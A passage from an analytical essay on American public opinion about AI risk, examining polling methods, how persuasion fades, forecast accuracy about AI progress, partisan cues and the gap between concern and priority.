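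Opinion can also stay flat because two effects cancel out. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If good experiences with chatbots reassured people while warnings alarmed them, overall opinion might not change.

Pollsters could learn more from surveys that run continuously. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index of American sentiment about AI that stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026. The index was based on interviews with more than 7,300 adults between 1 and 26 October, or about 280 a day if the interviews were evenly spread. If a major warning had appeared mid-month, researchers could have compared the roughly 2,000 people interviewed in the week before it with a similar number interviewed in the week after. With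 groups of that size, they could usually detect a change of about 4.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Less happens in two weeks than in a year, so there would be fewer other explanations for any change.

Comparing countries could also help show whether opinion follows speakers or events. Hinton's interviews reach audiences worldwide, but Stanford HAI found that nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed. The interviews can't by themselves explain why nervousness rose so much more there than elsewhere.

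### How fast persuasion fades

The timing of a poll matters because the effects of persuasion often fade. In the best-known study of this, the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised when and where the Texas governor's television advertisements ran during the 2006 campaign. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences at first, but the effect was gone within about a week.

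Suppose Coxon's warning raised some measure of concern by 8 points on 8 September. AP-NORC's interviewers started 16 days later. If half of the remaining effect faded every week, they would have found less than 2 points of it. If half faded every month, they would have found about 5.5 points. By Pew's next summer survey, the effect would be near zero either way. Yearly surveys can therefore show no change even if warnings sharply raise concern several times a year.

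Some persuasion lasts longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found that newspaper opinion pieces still affected readers' views a month later. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with an AI chatbot, which answered each person's reasons with facts. Belief in the theories fell by about a fifth and had not risen again two months later. These messages gave people more reasons than a 30-second advertisement can, so the effect of a warning that explains its evidence may last longer than that of one that relies on a famous name. But the studies also differed in topic, length and audience, so they do not prove that the reasons made the effects last longer.

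Comparable follow-ups on AI warnings are hard to find. Surveys before and after Soares's Harvard talk found that estimates rose, but they cannot show whether the rise lasted into the summer. The closest substitute is the experiment with online creators, in which the gap in policy views had disappeared by January but the difference in donations remained.

The jump in concern in Pew's 2023 figures looks unusual because it has lasted for three years. If that spring's warnings alone had caused it, it probably would have faded by 2024. A lasting cause, such as people's own contact with AI, a steady supply of new warnings, or worry about jobs, is more likely to have kept concern up than any single speaker.

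### Does the public track what AI can do?

People who follow the evidence should at least notice when AI improves. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. He estimated that what they predicted would take six months took between six and 18 months.

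The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and Todd sees none yet.

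Other reviews of forecasts reach less striking conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

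AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results for prominent people. By September it had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Hinton's that radiologists would become obsolete. Five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are more likely to be extreme. The results also fit Todd's finding better than they first appear to, because if a leader promises something in six months and it takes twelve, the site records a failure, while Todd records a small excess of optimism.

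By Todd's count, a listener would have done well to trust company leaders over superforecasters on the pace of AI, though not necessarily on extinction.

The public seems to have a reasonable idea of what AI can do now. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at Anthropic largely the same questions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of their report, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part in August 2026. The summary reports that the two groups broadly agreed about AI's present abilities but disagreed about what to expect by 2030.

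| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of time | 75% of time |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

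The last row makes it less clear that the groups agree about the present. They may have similar ideas of what AI can do but get very different amounts of use out of it. Staff at an AI company do a lot of programming, have the newest tools and know how to use them. When Sacher and colleagues put the answers into an economic model, it gave annual growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median member of the public and 17.1% for the median employee. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees profit if customers share that expectation.

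People who expect more from AI do not always fear it more. In Anthropic's two groups, those who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both. But experts expect more from AI than the public does and fear it less. Stanford HAI reports that experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%, and that 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to be good for how people do their jobs. The public's fear therefore cannot come mainly from exaggerated ideas of how fast the technology is improving.

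General concern has also not kept pace with AI's abilities. Between 2024 and 2026, AI went from solving about 2% of FrontierMath's problems to solving nearly all of them, while Pew's figure for concern moved from 51% to 52%. Few people follow mathematics tests, and being better at mathematics does not obviously make AI more dangerous, so concern need not track these scores exactly. But if concern depended on how powerful AI was, three years of rapid progress should have had some effect on it. The share of people expecting job losses rose from 64% to 71%, so that opinion may track capability more closely.

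Businesses show how expectations can improve when people can check them. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* used a US Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026 to compare firms' predictions of their own AI use with what they later did. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the expected rate. Managers find out within months whether a prediction about the office was right and adjust the next one, which people who worry about losing control of AI have no similar way to do.

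### Party cues and the example of climate change

An elite cue is a signal from a party or prominent figure that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. A voter with no time to study energy policy may adopt their party's view. When enough voters do this, opinions divide by party, even though the evidence is the same for everyone.

Climate change is the standard example. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Climate science had grown stronger in those years, so the two groups should have moved the same way if they had been following it. The national average rose a little, which could have looked like a modest response to the science.

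The sociologist Robert Brulle and his colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into one measure of public concern about climate change, then compared its changes with possible causes. What politicians in Washington said and did had a large effect, as did the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no visible effect, and new scientific findings had little. On climate, then, the public followed speakers more than events, although politicians may also talk more about a subject when voters already care about it.

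Opinion on AI was not dividing by party in this way in mid-2025. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in Pew's survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in every earlier year since 2021. In Anthropic's survey of almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to play a part in regulating AI, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

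In the latest poll, from September 2026, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. This 22-point gap can't be compared directly with the one-point gap Pew found 15 months earlier, because Pew asked about feelings and AP-NORC about speed. Republicans may always have been less worried than Democrats about the speed of development, so the two polls don't show that the parties split in between.

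Still, the answers follow the pattern one would expect if cues had begun to matter. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. The parties differed over how fast AI was developing and how important it was to compete with other countries, issues on which he had given Republicans a clear signal. They hardly differed over keeping AI under human control or protecting workers, where he had not told Republicans to disagree. But an older difference in values could produce the same result, since Republicans also put more weight on economic growth and Democrats on the environment, as they do on many subjects.

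Several things may slow the sorting. Despite the president's position, most Republicans say AI is moving too fast, and some Republican politicians disagree with him. Senator Hawley, for example, says AI works against working people. Voters also have little faith in their parties on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half think their party would handle AI better than the other.

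A party leader's change of position would test whether opinion follows speakers or events. If Trump backed a slowdown and Republicans' concern about the speed of AI development rose within weeks, with no new incident to explain it, they would be following him rather than the evidence. The same would apply to Democrats who became relaxed about AI because a Democratic president was promoting it.

### Stable answers, informed answers and priorities

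A poll result can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose 52 out of 100 people are more concerned than excited about AI. If ten of them calm down over the next year and ten others become worried, the result is again 52%. Only interviewing the same people repeatedly, as a panel survey does, can show that a fifth of them changed their answers.

People who give the same answer every year may still know little about AI. In Pew's survey of June 2025, 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, according to a summary on the personal website jc-aiwiki. That figure measures awareness, and would include someone who knew about AI only from *Terminator*. Learning more would not necessarily make such a person less worried. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about particular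 risks.

People can also worry about AI while using it in daily life. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that people are willing to use AI for chores but have persistent concerns about what it will do to society. These attitudes are consistent, because a person can use a chatbot to plan dinner and still dread what a much more powerful system might do.

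Concern about a risk is a poor guide to how highly people prioritize it, because they can be concerned about any number of things at once. In AP-NORC's poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and most also gave high importance to the environment and the economy. When the Seismic Foundation had people rank their worries about AI, existential risk came last.

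Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, shows how both results can be true. He brought up *Terminator* and said he had no control over where AI would end up, but his main concern was losing his job to a line of self-driving trucks on the motorway. He could honestly tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and then vote based on his concern about jobs.

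Campaigners and commentators disagree about whether a movement should start from people's present concerns. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that it should, and that people who put jobs and children first may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a movement that took up every grievance would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it had to bargain. A protest about the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 attracted a couple of hundred people at most, which supports McCoy's view that the subject does not yet draw crowds.

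To measure priority, pollsters have to make people choose. They could ask an open question about the country's most important problem, as Gallup does, and count how many people mention AI without a prompt. Or they could ask whether people would accept a sacrifice that matters to them. Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" does this only partly, because people who already think the AI industry is moving too fast would give up little by slowing it. A question about accepting higher taxes or a later cure for a disease would be a harder test.
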